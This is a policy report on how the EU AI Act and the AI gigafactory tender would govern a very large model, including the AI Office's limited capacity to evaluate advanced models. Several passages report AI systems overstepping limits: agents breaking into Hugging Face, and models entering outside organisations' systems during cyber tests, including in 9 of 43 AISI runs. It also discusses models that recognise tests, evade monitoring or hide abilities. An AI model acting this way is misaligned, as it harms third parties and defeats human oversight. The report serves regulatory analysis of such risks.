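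Under Article 53, all providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepted the developers' argument against the systemic-risk classification, the developers of a model with published weights would no longer have the systemic-risk duties and could also claim this exemption, which would leave only the copyright policy and the summary from the four duties above.

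The Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change or the developers misled it. It can also designate the model later, but the weights may be public before it does either.

### Duties during training

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run and expects developers to manage its risks from then on.

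The Act says little about how to do this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, who can choose whether to sign it.

Developers who sign have to adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework sets out which risks they will test for and what level of risk they will accept. They always have to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. During training, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as each time the training compute reaches a certain amount. If the developers gave notice on the first day of the 88-day training run,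 the framework would be due 28 days into it.

The Code also requires developers to protect the model from theft, including by insiders, until they publish or delete its weights. But it waives this commitment for a model less capable than one anybody can already download. A European model that trailed the best open Chinese models, as Mistral's Large 4 does, might qualify. Article 55 would still legally require its developers to protect the model, but the Code's more detailed measures would not apply.

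Developers who don't sign the Code of Practice must show in some other way that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They can expect more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Signing can also reduce a fine.

### Whether the Act applies before release

In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the Act to mean that a model's life begins with training. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

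The developers could cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which the developers have not yet done.

The best argument that some duties apply before a model's release comes from Article 52, which requires notification as soon as it becomes known that a model will meet the threshold. The Act's introductory text explains that providers can know this before training ends, and such early notification would make little sense if no duty applied before release. This argument works well for developers who plan to release their model, but much less well for those who never intend to.

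Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, further complicates the question of internal use. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

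| What the developers do with the model | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights or sell access in the EU | Yes |
| Use it internally in ways that are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU | Yes, in the Commission's view |
| Use it only for other internal work | Unclear; recital 97 supports both answers |
| Train and test it before a planned release | Yes, in the Commission's view, but Article 2(8) supports the opposite answer |
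| Develop and use it solely for scientific research | No, under Article 2(6) |

These distinctions became important in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026). The same article, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that in mid-October lawyers were still disputing how far the Act applied to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

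The gigafactory developers would have a weaker case than OpenAI that the Act doesn't apply, because they have announced a release and notified the Commission, which OpenAI did not do for its internal research model. If they cancelled the release after training and kept the model for themselves, much of that difference would disappear.

### The company that runs the site

Since the site operator is not the provider, it doesn't have to ask what its customers are training, measure the compute against the threshold or notify the AI Office. Similarly, when a developer uploads a model to a website that hosts it, the guidelines treat the developer as the provider, not the website.

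This makes the duty to protect a model's physical infrastructure awkward to carry out. The law places it on the developers, but the operator controls the doors, the network and most of the staff with access to the machines, so the developers would have to get that protection through their rental contract. The operator also has to follow general EU cybersecurity law, which covers data centres and cloud services, but those rules don't concern what a customer's model can do.

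If the operator released a model of its own, it would become a provider like any other.

### Evaluation before release

After 88 days, the developers have a finished base model and probably spend some months improving and testing it. Article 55 requires them to evaluate it with methods that reflect the state of the art, but doesn't require anyone independent to repeat the tests.

The Code goes further and asks signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched and found nobody suitable. The developers then compare the results with the limits in their own framework and decide whether to go ahead. They must give the AI Office a report on the model and its risks, in most cases by the day of release. If the report arrives that day, officials can't read it before people start downloading the weights.

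The Commission therefore needs to act earlier if it wants to examine the model itself. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when that information is insufficient. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to everything the developers' own employees can see. Officials can also require the developers to switch off logging, so that nobody learns which tests the officials ran. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

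All these obligations fall on the provider. If evaluators wanted to test the model inside the gigafactory, the provider would have to make sure the operator let them in.

The same regulation contains the closest thing to an emergency power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including a ban on placing the model on the market. Under Article 93, the Commission can also request safeguards after an evaluation has raised serious concerns, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

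### Release and incidents

A recall can't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so the Commission has to use nearly all its useful powers over this model between notification and release. Whether the AI Office has the staff and tools to do that is a separate problem.

The developers also lose control over changes to the model. Somebody who retrains it to remove its safeguards becomes the provider of the new version only if the retraining uses more than about a third of the original compute, or 10^26 FLOP. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission argues that the original developers can't reasonably foresee the risks created by very large modifications, which implies that the developers should consider the risks of smaller ones. Before release, they should therefore test how dangerous the model becomes after retraining that uses little compute.

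The duty to report serious incidents continues after release. It covers deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The AI Office also counts serious security breaches, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out of the developers' control. The Act requires a report without undue delay, and the Code sets deadlines for the first one:

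- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious security breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm

If the model escaped a test at the gigafactory in its second month and broke into a hospital's network, the developers would have five days under the Code to report it, or two if the attack seriously disrupted the hospital. In the Commission's view, they would have to report it even though the model had not been released. After release, the developers might never hear of a similar attack, because they can't see what other people do with their own copies of the model.

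### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent the requests to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

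Ten days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received them because of the summer's incidents, after the AI Office decided that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient.

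The Commission has used Article 91, but by early December it doesn't seem to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, measures under Article 93 or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

Fines would probably worry the gigafactory developers less than they worry OpenAI. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover below €500 million faces at most €15 million. The training run would take about 211 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly €530 million at the tender's illustrative price of €2.50 per hour. A €15 million fine would be less than 3% of that cost. For a new company formed to train one model, losing the right to release it would be a much more serious threat.

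### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the Act but left the rules for systemic-risk models almost unchanged. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and did not amend Articles 51 to 55, the Commission's powers in Articles 91 to 93 or the fines in Article 101. Its best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

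The Commission has lost the power to approve a code of practice by a legal act and give it general validity throughout the EU, which makes the Code of Practice slightly weaker. The Commission now only assesses whether the Code is adequate and publishes the result. Developers who refuse to sign the safety and security chapter can therefore be more confident that it will remain voluntary.

The Omnibus also says that the AI Office must have adequate resources, but it names no sum and keeps the funding subject to the normal budget procedure. It strengthens the Office's control over AI systems (finished applications such as chatbots) when the same company or group develops both the application and its underlying model. Officials can enter such a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income.

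If the gigafactory developers offered a chatbot based on their model, officials could inspect their offices in connection with the chatbot. But if they only published the weights, the AI Office would have to rely on its powers over models, which let it access the model but not search premises.

### Public developers and a public supervisor

According to the European Commission, if several public bodies trained the model together, the provider would usually be the body that coordinated the project, but it could also be the consortium as a whole. The Commission would decide case by case. Three ministries that paid a company to develop a model and released it under a joint name could not pass the duties to the company just because it did the technical work. They might still avoid the duties by arguing that publishing a model for the common good isn't commercial, since the Act applies to models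 supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. To prevent that dispute, the partners could name one provider in their agreement and have it accept the duties whether or not the release counts as commercial.

The Commission could face a conflict of interest because it promotes the gigafactories, while its AI Office would supervise any model trained there with EU-funded computing time. Virkkunen speaks publicly for both the sites and the supervision. Officials considering whether to delay a flagship European model would know how much the Commission wanted it to succeed. They can, however, leave the testing to outside experts. Before appointing an independent expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. EU rules also call for the scientists on the AI Office's advisory panel to be independent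 of every provider, and the panel can alert the office to a dangerous model on its own initiative. These safeguards address the experts' ties to developers but not to the Commission, which appoints them and decides what to do with their findings. They would be more convincing if the Commission also committed to publishing the experts' conclusions on any model it had helped to fund.

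## The EU's present capacity to evaluate advanced models

By early December 2026, the AI Office had the legal power to test advanced models but had not announced a test of its own. Its safety unit has about 40 people. It is paying contractors about €9 million to develop tests, and it can call on a panel of scientists and on the Commission's research centre. None of them seems to have computing time set aside on EuroHPC's machines. Whether these resources are enough depends on how much work an evaluation takes and how much of it the EU can leave to the developers.

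### What an evaluation involves

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI ran a "capture-the-flag" exercise 43 times, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

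Testers need a version without safeguards because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. They also need the version customers will get, to find out whether anyone can bypass its safeguards.

In nine of the 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as it usually did in cyber tests then but no longer does. With so few runs, the true rate of such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. If a model did something dangerous in 1% of runs, testers would miss it in 43 runs about two times in three, and they would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

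A model may do poorly on a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. To bring it out, which is called elicitation, testers give the model better tools, rewrite the instructions, let it reason for longer or let it try again. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and this higher figure is the one that matters if an attacker can keep trying. Testers may also retrain the model on similar tasks, but this requires its weights or the developer's help.

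Biological tests are harder to design because testers can't let a model help make a real weapon. Instead, they ask the model difficult questions written by specialists, or study how beginners perform harmless laboratory work with and without the model. The beginner studies need participants, a laboratory and often weeks of work.

Tests for loss of control check whether a model would evade monitoring, sabotage its work or hide what it can do. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic concedes in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

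Evaluators therefore also want to see how a model behaves in ordinary use, which requires access to the developer's records, and these can be enormous. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. To repeat this, a regulator would need the records, a capable model to read them and a good reason to trust that model.

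Few evaluators publish how many hours they spend on an evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a four-week period and looked at the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. If, for example, five specialists spent six weeks on each of the four risks in the Code of Practice, evaluating one model would take 120 person-weeks, or more than two and a half years of one person's work.

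### The AI Office's safety unit

In June 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later, Stan (2026) put the unit's staff at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The two figures may count contract staff or unfilled posts differently.

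The rest of the Office does other work. The Office promotes European AI as well as supervising it, and one of the six units the European Commission lists is for excellence in AI and robotics.

If half of a 40-person unit worked only on evaluations, the unit could examine seven or eight models a year at 120 person-weeks each. Half is probably an overestimate, because the same people also have to read the developers' safety frameworks and reports, follow up incidents and manage the contractors. A team with mostly cybersecurity expertise would also need help with biological tests.

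The Commission is recruiting. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts to become available across the two during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of that year. Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and found the planned staff and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

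The Office has struggled to fill senior posts before. In 2025, it still had no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also notes that the unit had managed to recruit from Google and AISI, so some people with this experience are willing to work in Brussels. But the Commission can't count on having 40 of them in place soon after it advertises.

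The Commission doesn't seem to publish a separate budget for the safety unit. The clearest public figure for spending on evaluation is the value of its outside contracts.

### The €9 million in contracts

In 2025, the AI Office invited bids for technical help with AI safety, worth €9.08 million in total. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology, and bids closed on 25 August that year, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The tender has six lots:

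| Subject | Maximum value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Risks to society, such as the erosion of democracy | about €2.3 million together with the next lot |
| Software for testing AI agents | see above |

The Office wants this help to monitor compliance and assess risks, according to the tender notice reproduced in lrvalstybe.lt's *Belgija*. Contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes too high. They then build new tests that only the Commission can use, according to the tender database AuftragSelect. Keeping the tests private makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the tests are.

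FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the consortium for the first lot. It will supply the Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include GovAI, the French non-profit SaferAI, and SecureBio, which develops biological tests and has a similar contract with the US government. SecureBio (2026) announced the award on 3 February, more than five months after bidding closed. Three days later, the consultancy Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) that it was working on the risks to society. It is less clear who is working on the other four lots.

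No results from these contracts seem to be public yet. Given the private tests, this says little about whether the work is going well.

The amounts are small for what they have to cover. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, including overheads, €9.08 million pays for about 60 person-years of work, before any spending on computing power. The first lot pays for 12 person-years, divided among at least six organisations. That could produce a good set of tests, but the tests also have to be run on each new model and replaced when they become too easy. The evaluation capacity that the Commission plans for 2027 could take on some of this work.

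### The scientific panel and the Joint Research Centre

The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. They help the Office classify models and develop evaluation methods. In February 2026, *AI related EU Policy Initiatives* (2026), a slide deck from the Cypriot standards body CYS, still listed setting up the panel among the tasks for implementing the Act.

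Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert has to name the provider and give the facts and reasons. The Commission can then request information or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. No alert seems to have become public yet.

The panel has no power to enter a laboratory or demand a model. If its members need information from a provider, they have to ask the Commission to request it. They are most likely to spot a danger in a model that is already available, because they or their colleagues can try it out. They would probably know nothing about a model still in training at a gigafactory unless the AI Office or someone working on the model told them.

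The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, mostly works on methods. In 2025, it published studies on how to classify general-purpose models, when a modified model counts as a new one, and how far standard benchmarks can measure systemic risks. The AI Office can use this work to decide which models to examine and how much weight to give a test score. But the centre doesn't seem to have published a full evaluation of any leading model's dangerous capabilities.

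A fourth body, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, supports the Commission on security. Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model in 2026. At the time, the AI Office couldn't yet compel developers to give it access.

### Computing power and secure access

Bas and Acelas proposed that EuroHPC reserve computing time for the AI Office. There is no public sign that it has done so for the Office, the panel or the Joint Research Centre. EuroHPC can give projects special access, as it did for OpenEuroLLM, so the Commission might be able to arrange similar access without a new programme.

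Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight each. Suppose testers put 50 billion tokens through a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. With two operations per parameter and token, this takes

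2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^10 = 10^22 FLOP,

a thousandth of the AI Act's threshold. Chips run finished models less efficiently than they train new ones. At 10% utilisation, the tests would take about 28,000 H100-hours, or 39 chips for a month. At the gigafactory tender's sample price of €2.50 an hour, that costs €70,000. Retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities, or searching millions of transcripts, would add to the bill.

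The Office could therefore already afford the computing power for many tests, but it would have more trouble finding somewhere secure to run them. It can rent ordinary cloud servers to test a model whose weights are public. But a developer with an unreleased model will want much better protection against theft, and the Mythos 5 test shows why the machines should also be cut off from the internet. The Office could instead test on the developer's own machines, as the EU's rules allow, but it would then depend on the developer to set them up properly.

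### Whether the AI Office has tested a model

The AI Office has taken part in joint tests with other countries' institutes through an international network. The participants used the tests to compare methods, not to decide whether a developer had broken the law. When the Office began enforcing the Act in August, it started by asking developers for information. Its first formal letters to them were headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler.

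On 27 November, the Office announced an online workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside experts work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what these evaluators should see, how long they should stay, what qualifications they need and when a company may censor their findings. The Office has also held a workshop on who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

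An office that still has to ask these questions is probably not ready to run an embedded evaluation itself. But the practice is new everywhere. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced only on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has.

### Other institutes

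AISI, the obvious comparison, had more than 100 technical staff, a budget of about £66 million a year and priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, according to its own figures from 2025. Its annual budget is about eight times the total value of the AI Office's six contracts. It tested more than 30 models in the roughly two years to the end of 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, NIST, is much smaller. In 2025, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own servers. The AI Office could do the same with any openly released model, without using its legal powers or waiting for the developer to cooperate.

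| | AI Office safety unit | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 36 to just over 40 | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | No headcount published |
| Money | No separate budget published; €9 million in contracts | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress in some years |
| Computing power | No reserved time announced | Priority access to public supercomputers | Own and rented servers |
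| Access to unreleased models | Legal right, in the Commission's view | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

AISI examined 30 models in two years, or 15 a year, with about 100 technical staff. At that rate, an EU unit of 40 could examine about six a year. This estimate is very rough, since AISI also does research and was smaller at first, but it is close to the seven or eight estimated above. The AI Office has written to more than 30 providers. Not all of them have systemic-risk models, but those that do may release several a year.

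The EU has a legal advantage over AISI and CAISI because a provider that refuses the AI Office access risks a fine, while a developer can end a voluntary agreement with either body. However, AISI has years of practice using the access it gets, and developers have had less reason to treat it as an opponent.

National bodies in the EU could provide some of the missing staff. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, founded in 2025, brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. Spain has a supervisory agency for AI, and Germany is planning its own institute. But only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so a national institute would need the developer's agreement or an appointment from the Commission to test an unreleased model.

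### Checking the developers' own tests

The Commission responds to worries about its capacity by saying that the Act makes developers responsible for testing. The AI Office then has to check their work, which takes fewer people. Virkkunen's reply to Parliament put developers' responsibility first, followed by the Office's checks through mandatory requests for information and, "where necessary", access to models. Medicines regulators similarly examine the results of trials run by drug companies.

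METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the Risk Report. They could read more than the public could, but they couldn't test the models or inspect the company. An AI Office official relying on a provider's report would be in much the same position.

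Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

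Three people working from one document found serious weaknesses in a leading developer's argument, which supports part of the Commission's case. A unit of 40 could do the same for many models if its staff were as experienced as METR's and it had the right to see unpublished versions.

The review also shows when reading is no longer enough. Models' limited abilities are a good reason for reassurance only while they last. As models improve, a regulator will need to know whether the safeguards work, which requires testing them or watching them in operation. If the AI Office had reached the same conclusion as Jurkovic and colleagues, its next step would have been to run its own evaluation.

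An earlier review shows even more clearly what independent tests add. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too crude, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

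In this case, checking the paperwork would have given a false alarm. It could also give false reassurance, if a report looks convincing because the model behaved well in tests it had recognised. METR (2026) raised this problem in March as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Even extensive access leaves some questions open. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, evaluators with extensive non-public data agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that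 evidence was open to several interpretations, and outsiders can't check most of the reasons for METR's verdict. The AI Office could see such material, though it would probably have to keep it secret too.

The comparison with medicines is also weak because drug regulators can hold companies to settled rules about what a trial has to show, and AI has few such rules. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers still partly decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. It also notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would take the EU well beyond checking documents.

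The AI Office might have less to check for a model from a gigafactory. Anthropic's August report is more than 80 pages long, and the company has years of experience testing its own models. A European consortium training its first systemic-risk model would have to build that expertise as it worked, and could easily leave out a test that the Office could not run itself.

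## What the gigafactory tender says about evaluation and control

EuroHPC's tender doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report a large training run or set aside computing power for evaluators. It contains many controls on who owns a gigafactory, who uses it and whose laws apply there. Some of these could help an evaluator, but they mainly protect the sites from attack and foreign interference. On this evidence, the EU is building the computing power first and relying on existing law to oversee the models.

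The tender uses "trustworthy" mainly to mean that the EU controls the site and its data. EuroHPC JU wants each gigafactory to be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI", and asks bidders for three assurances. Data in the core systems must stay within the EU's legal boundaries, the site's management must be subject to EU or national jurisdiction, and the infrastructure must be independent of entities from outside the EU. A consortium could give all three assurances and still have a customer who trained a model that was very good at breaking into hospital networks.

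### Where testing could have appeared

The scoring principles, which set out what the experts should look for in each bid, don't mention dangerous-capability tests either. EuroHPC JU asks bidders to analyse the risks of their project and lists examples, including cost overruns, obsolete technology, construction delays, security breaches and unstable energy supply. None of the examples concerns what a customer's model might do. Bidders must have built and run a data centre of at least 5 MW and earned at least €5 million from a varied group of customers, but they don't need experience in safety-testing models.

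The tender does involve running well-known models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1, but only to measure the site's speed.

EuroHPC JU's pre-tender Q&A covered funding, national commitments and the choice of winners, but not model testing. The parts of Article 12b of the EuroHPC Regulation that the tender cites concern the sites' size, ownership, costs, selection and public oversight. The Council of the EU cited the AI Act in the first recital of its text amending that regulation, and referred to the EU's role in "setting guardrails" for AI. In November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites more time but did not change the call documents.

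The model contract, a separate annex, could contain further duties. The specifications refer to it for service levels, future prices and the approval of some foreign users (Article I.18). It would be odd for EuroHPC to put a major duty to test AI models in the contract without mentioning it in 133 pages of specifications, but the specifications alone don't rule it out.

EuroHPC expected customers to train very large models. The scoring principles mention "AI frontier models". A public buyer that asked for an undivided block of chips would know about a large training run in advance, but the tender doesn't require it to tell the AI Office. A private customer wouldn't have to request such a block.

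### Compliance with the AI Act

EuroHPC JU requires each gigafactory project to comply with the AI Act and asks bidders for "proof of planned compliance". The site's software must also be compatible with the Act. These requirements apply throughout the contract, so an operator that broke the Act would presumably also breach its contract.

This requirement adds little oversight of systemic-risk models, since the gigafactory operator is not normally the model's provider. The operator could comply fully while a customer trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and never notified the Commission.

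### Screening users

Every site must screen requests for access to any of its computing capacity. EuroHPC JU lets the bidders design the screening and has experts score their designs. A consortium could ask customers how much training compute they plan to use, but it doesn't have to.

If a proposed agreement with someone from outside the EU might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security, the Public Governance Body must approve it first. The operator screens the agreements, so it will probably decide which ones to refer to the Body, unless the contract sets stricter rules.

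EuroHPC seems to have relaxed its position on foreign users over the summer. In June, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of explicitly non-binding slides, limited users to "like-minded countries", the same ones whose companies could bid. The final tender opens the sites to users worldwide, subject to screening. A Chinese developer could now apply to use a site, even though China isn't on the list of countries whose companies can bid.

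The screening is mainly about who the customer is. An American start-up might need approval to rent a few hundred chips, while a European company could rent the whole site for three months without it. The European consortium imagined earlier, which trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would probably pass easily.

### The Public Governance Body

Each gigafactory will have a Public Governance Body made up of the Commission and the member states that fund the site. According to EuroHPC JU, it has four main tasks:

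- approving major changes to the site's legal, financial or ownership structure
- approving significant changes to its strategic purpose
- approving access for foreign users who raise concerns
- monitoring what types of users the site has and how the operator screens them

The first of these could matter for safety, because the body could refuse to let a foreign AI developer buy a gigafactory to train its own models there. It couldn't use the same power to stop an existing customer's training run, since the run wouldn't change the site's owners or purpose.

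Its power over screening is weaker. If it finds the operator's checks inadequate, it "may suggest" further measures. The specifications don't give it the right to inspect a model, see how much computing power a particular customer has used or halt a run.

The Commission could send someone from the AI Office as one of its representatives, which would at least give the Office regular information about the site's customers. But the body's members also want the gigafactory to succeed, so they wouldn't be independent evaluators.

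### Terms for anchor customers

Private anchor customers can run their share of a site largely as they like, and their services may be exempt from the site's general sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC JU extends this exemption to the rule that data must stay in the EU, and makes these customers responsible for managing the data in their share of the site.

The operator's duty to supervise and screen end users still applies to the entire site "without exception", whatever the commercial arrangement.

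This could be hard to carry out. Suppose a cloud company rents 20,000 H100-equivalents and divides them among 50 customers. The operator knows how many chips the cloud company rents, but may not know who is using them on a given day or for what. It would have to get that information from the cloud company, which might regard its customer list as a trade secret. Bidders have to explain their screening procedure, so they could make disclosing this information a condition of the rental.

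The sovereignty rules require logs and other operational data from the site's core systems to be stored in the EU. A useful side effect is that records of chip use should stay within reach of European authorities. But if a model is trained in an anchor customer's share, the more detailed records could be abroad. The specifications also don't set out how long the operator must keep usage records for oversight, or require it to share them with the AI Office.

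The next table applies the tender's main controls to a European company that rents most of a site to train a very large model.

| Control | Who acts | Would it bring the training run to the AI Office's attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the AI Act | The operator | No, unless the operator is also the provider |
| User screening | The operator | Only if the operator asks about training plans and passes on the answer |
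| Approval of foreign users | The Public Governance Body | No, because the company is European |
| Monitoring of users | The Public Governance Body | Possibly, but the body monitors types of users rather than models |
| Extra security for sensitive work | The operator and the customer | No, although it could make the run safer |
| Priority for very heavy public jobs | The public buyers and the operator | Only if the run uses public access time and a buyer tells the Office |

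The AI Act would still require the company itself to notify the Commission, and none of these controls gives the Commission a reliable way to find out if the company fails to do so.

### Security for sensitive work

When customers use a gigafactory for sensitive work, such as defence research or simulations of critical infrastructure, the operator has to provide stronger security. The tender calls this work "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. The security measures include physical protection and compliance with NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive.

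A general-purpose model might not fall into this category when training begins. Its developer could describe it as an office assistant and discover months later that it was also good at finding flaws in software. Unless somebody reclassified the project, the extra protection might not apply.

EuroHPC JU rewards some security features that are close to what evaluators need. Bidders can offer "air-gapped" zones, which have no connection to outside networks and have their own keys and monitoring. They can also offer confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a program is using it. An AI Office team could use an air-gapped zone to test an unreleased model without exposing its weights to other customers.

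However, these features are mainly meant to keep outsiders away from customers' data. Evaluators also have to stop the model from reaching outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. An air-gapped zone does both, but encrypting a machine's memory doesn't stop an agent on it from attacking another company if the machine has an internet connection.

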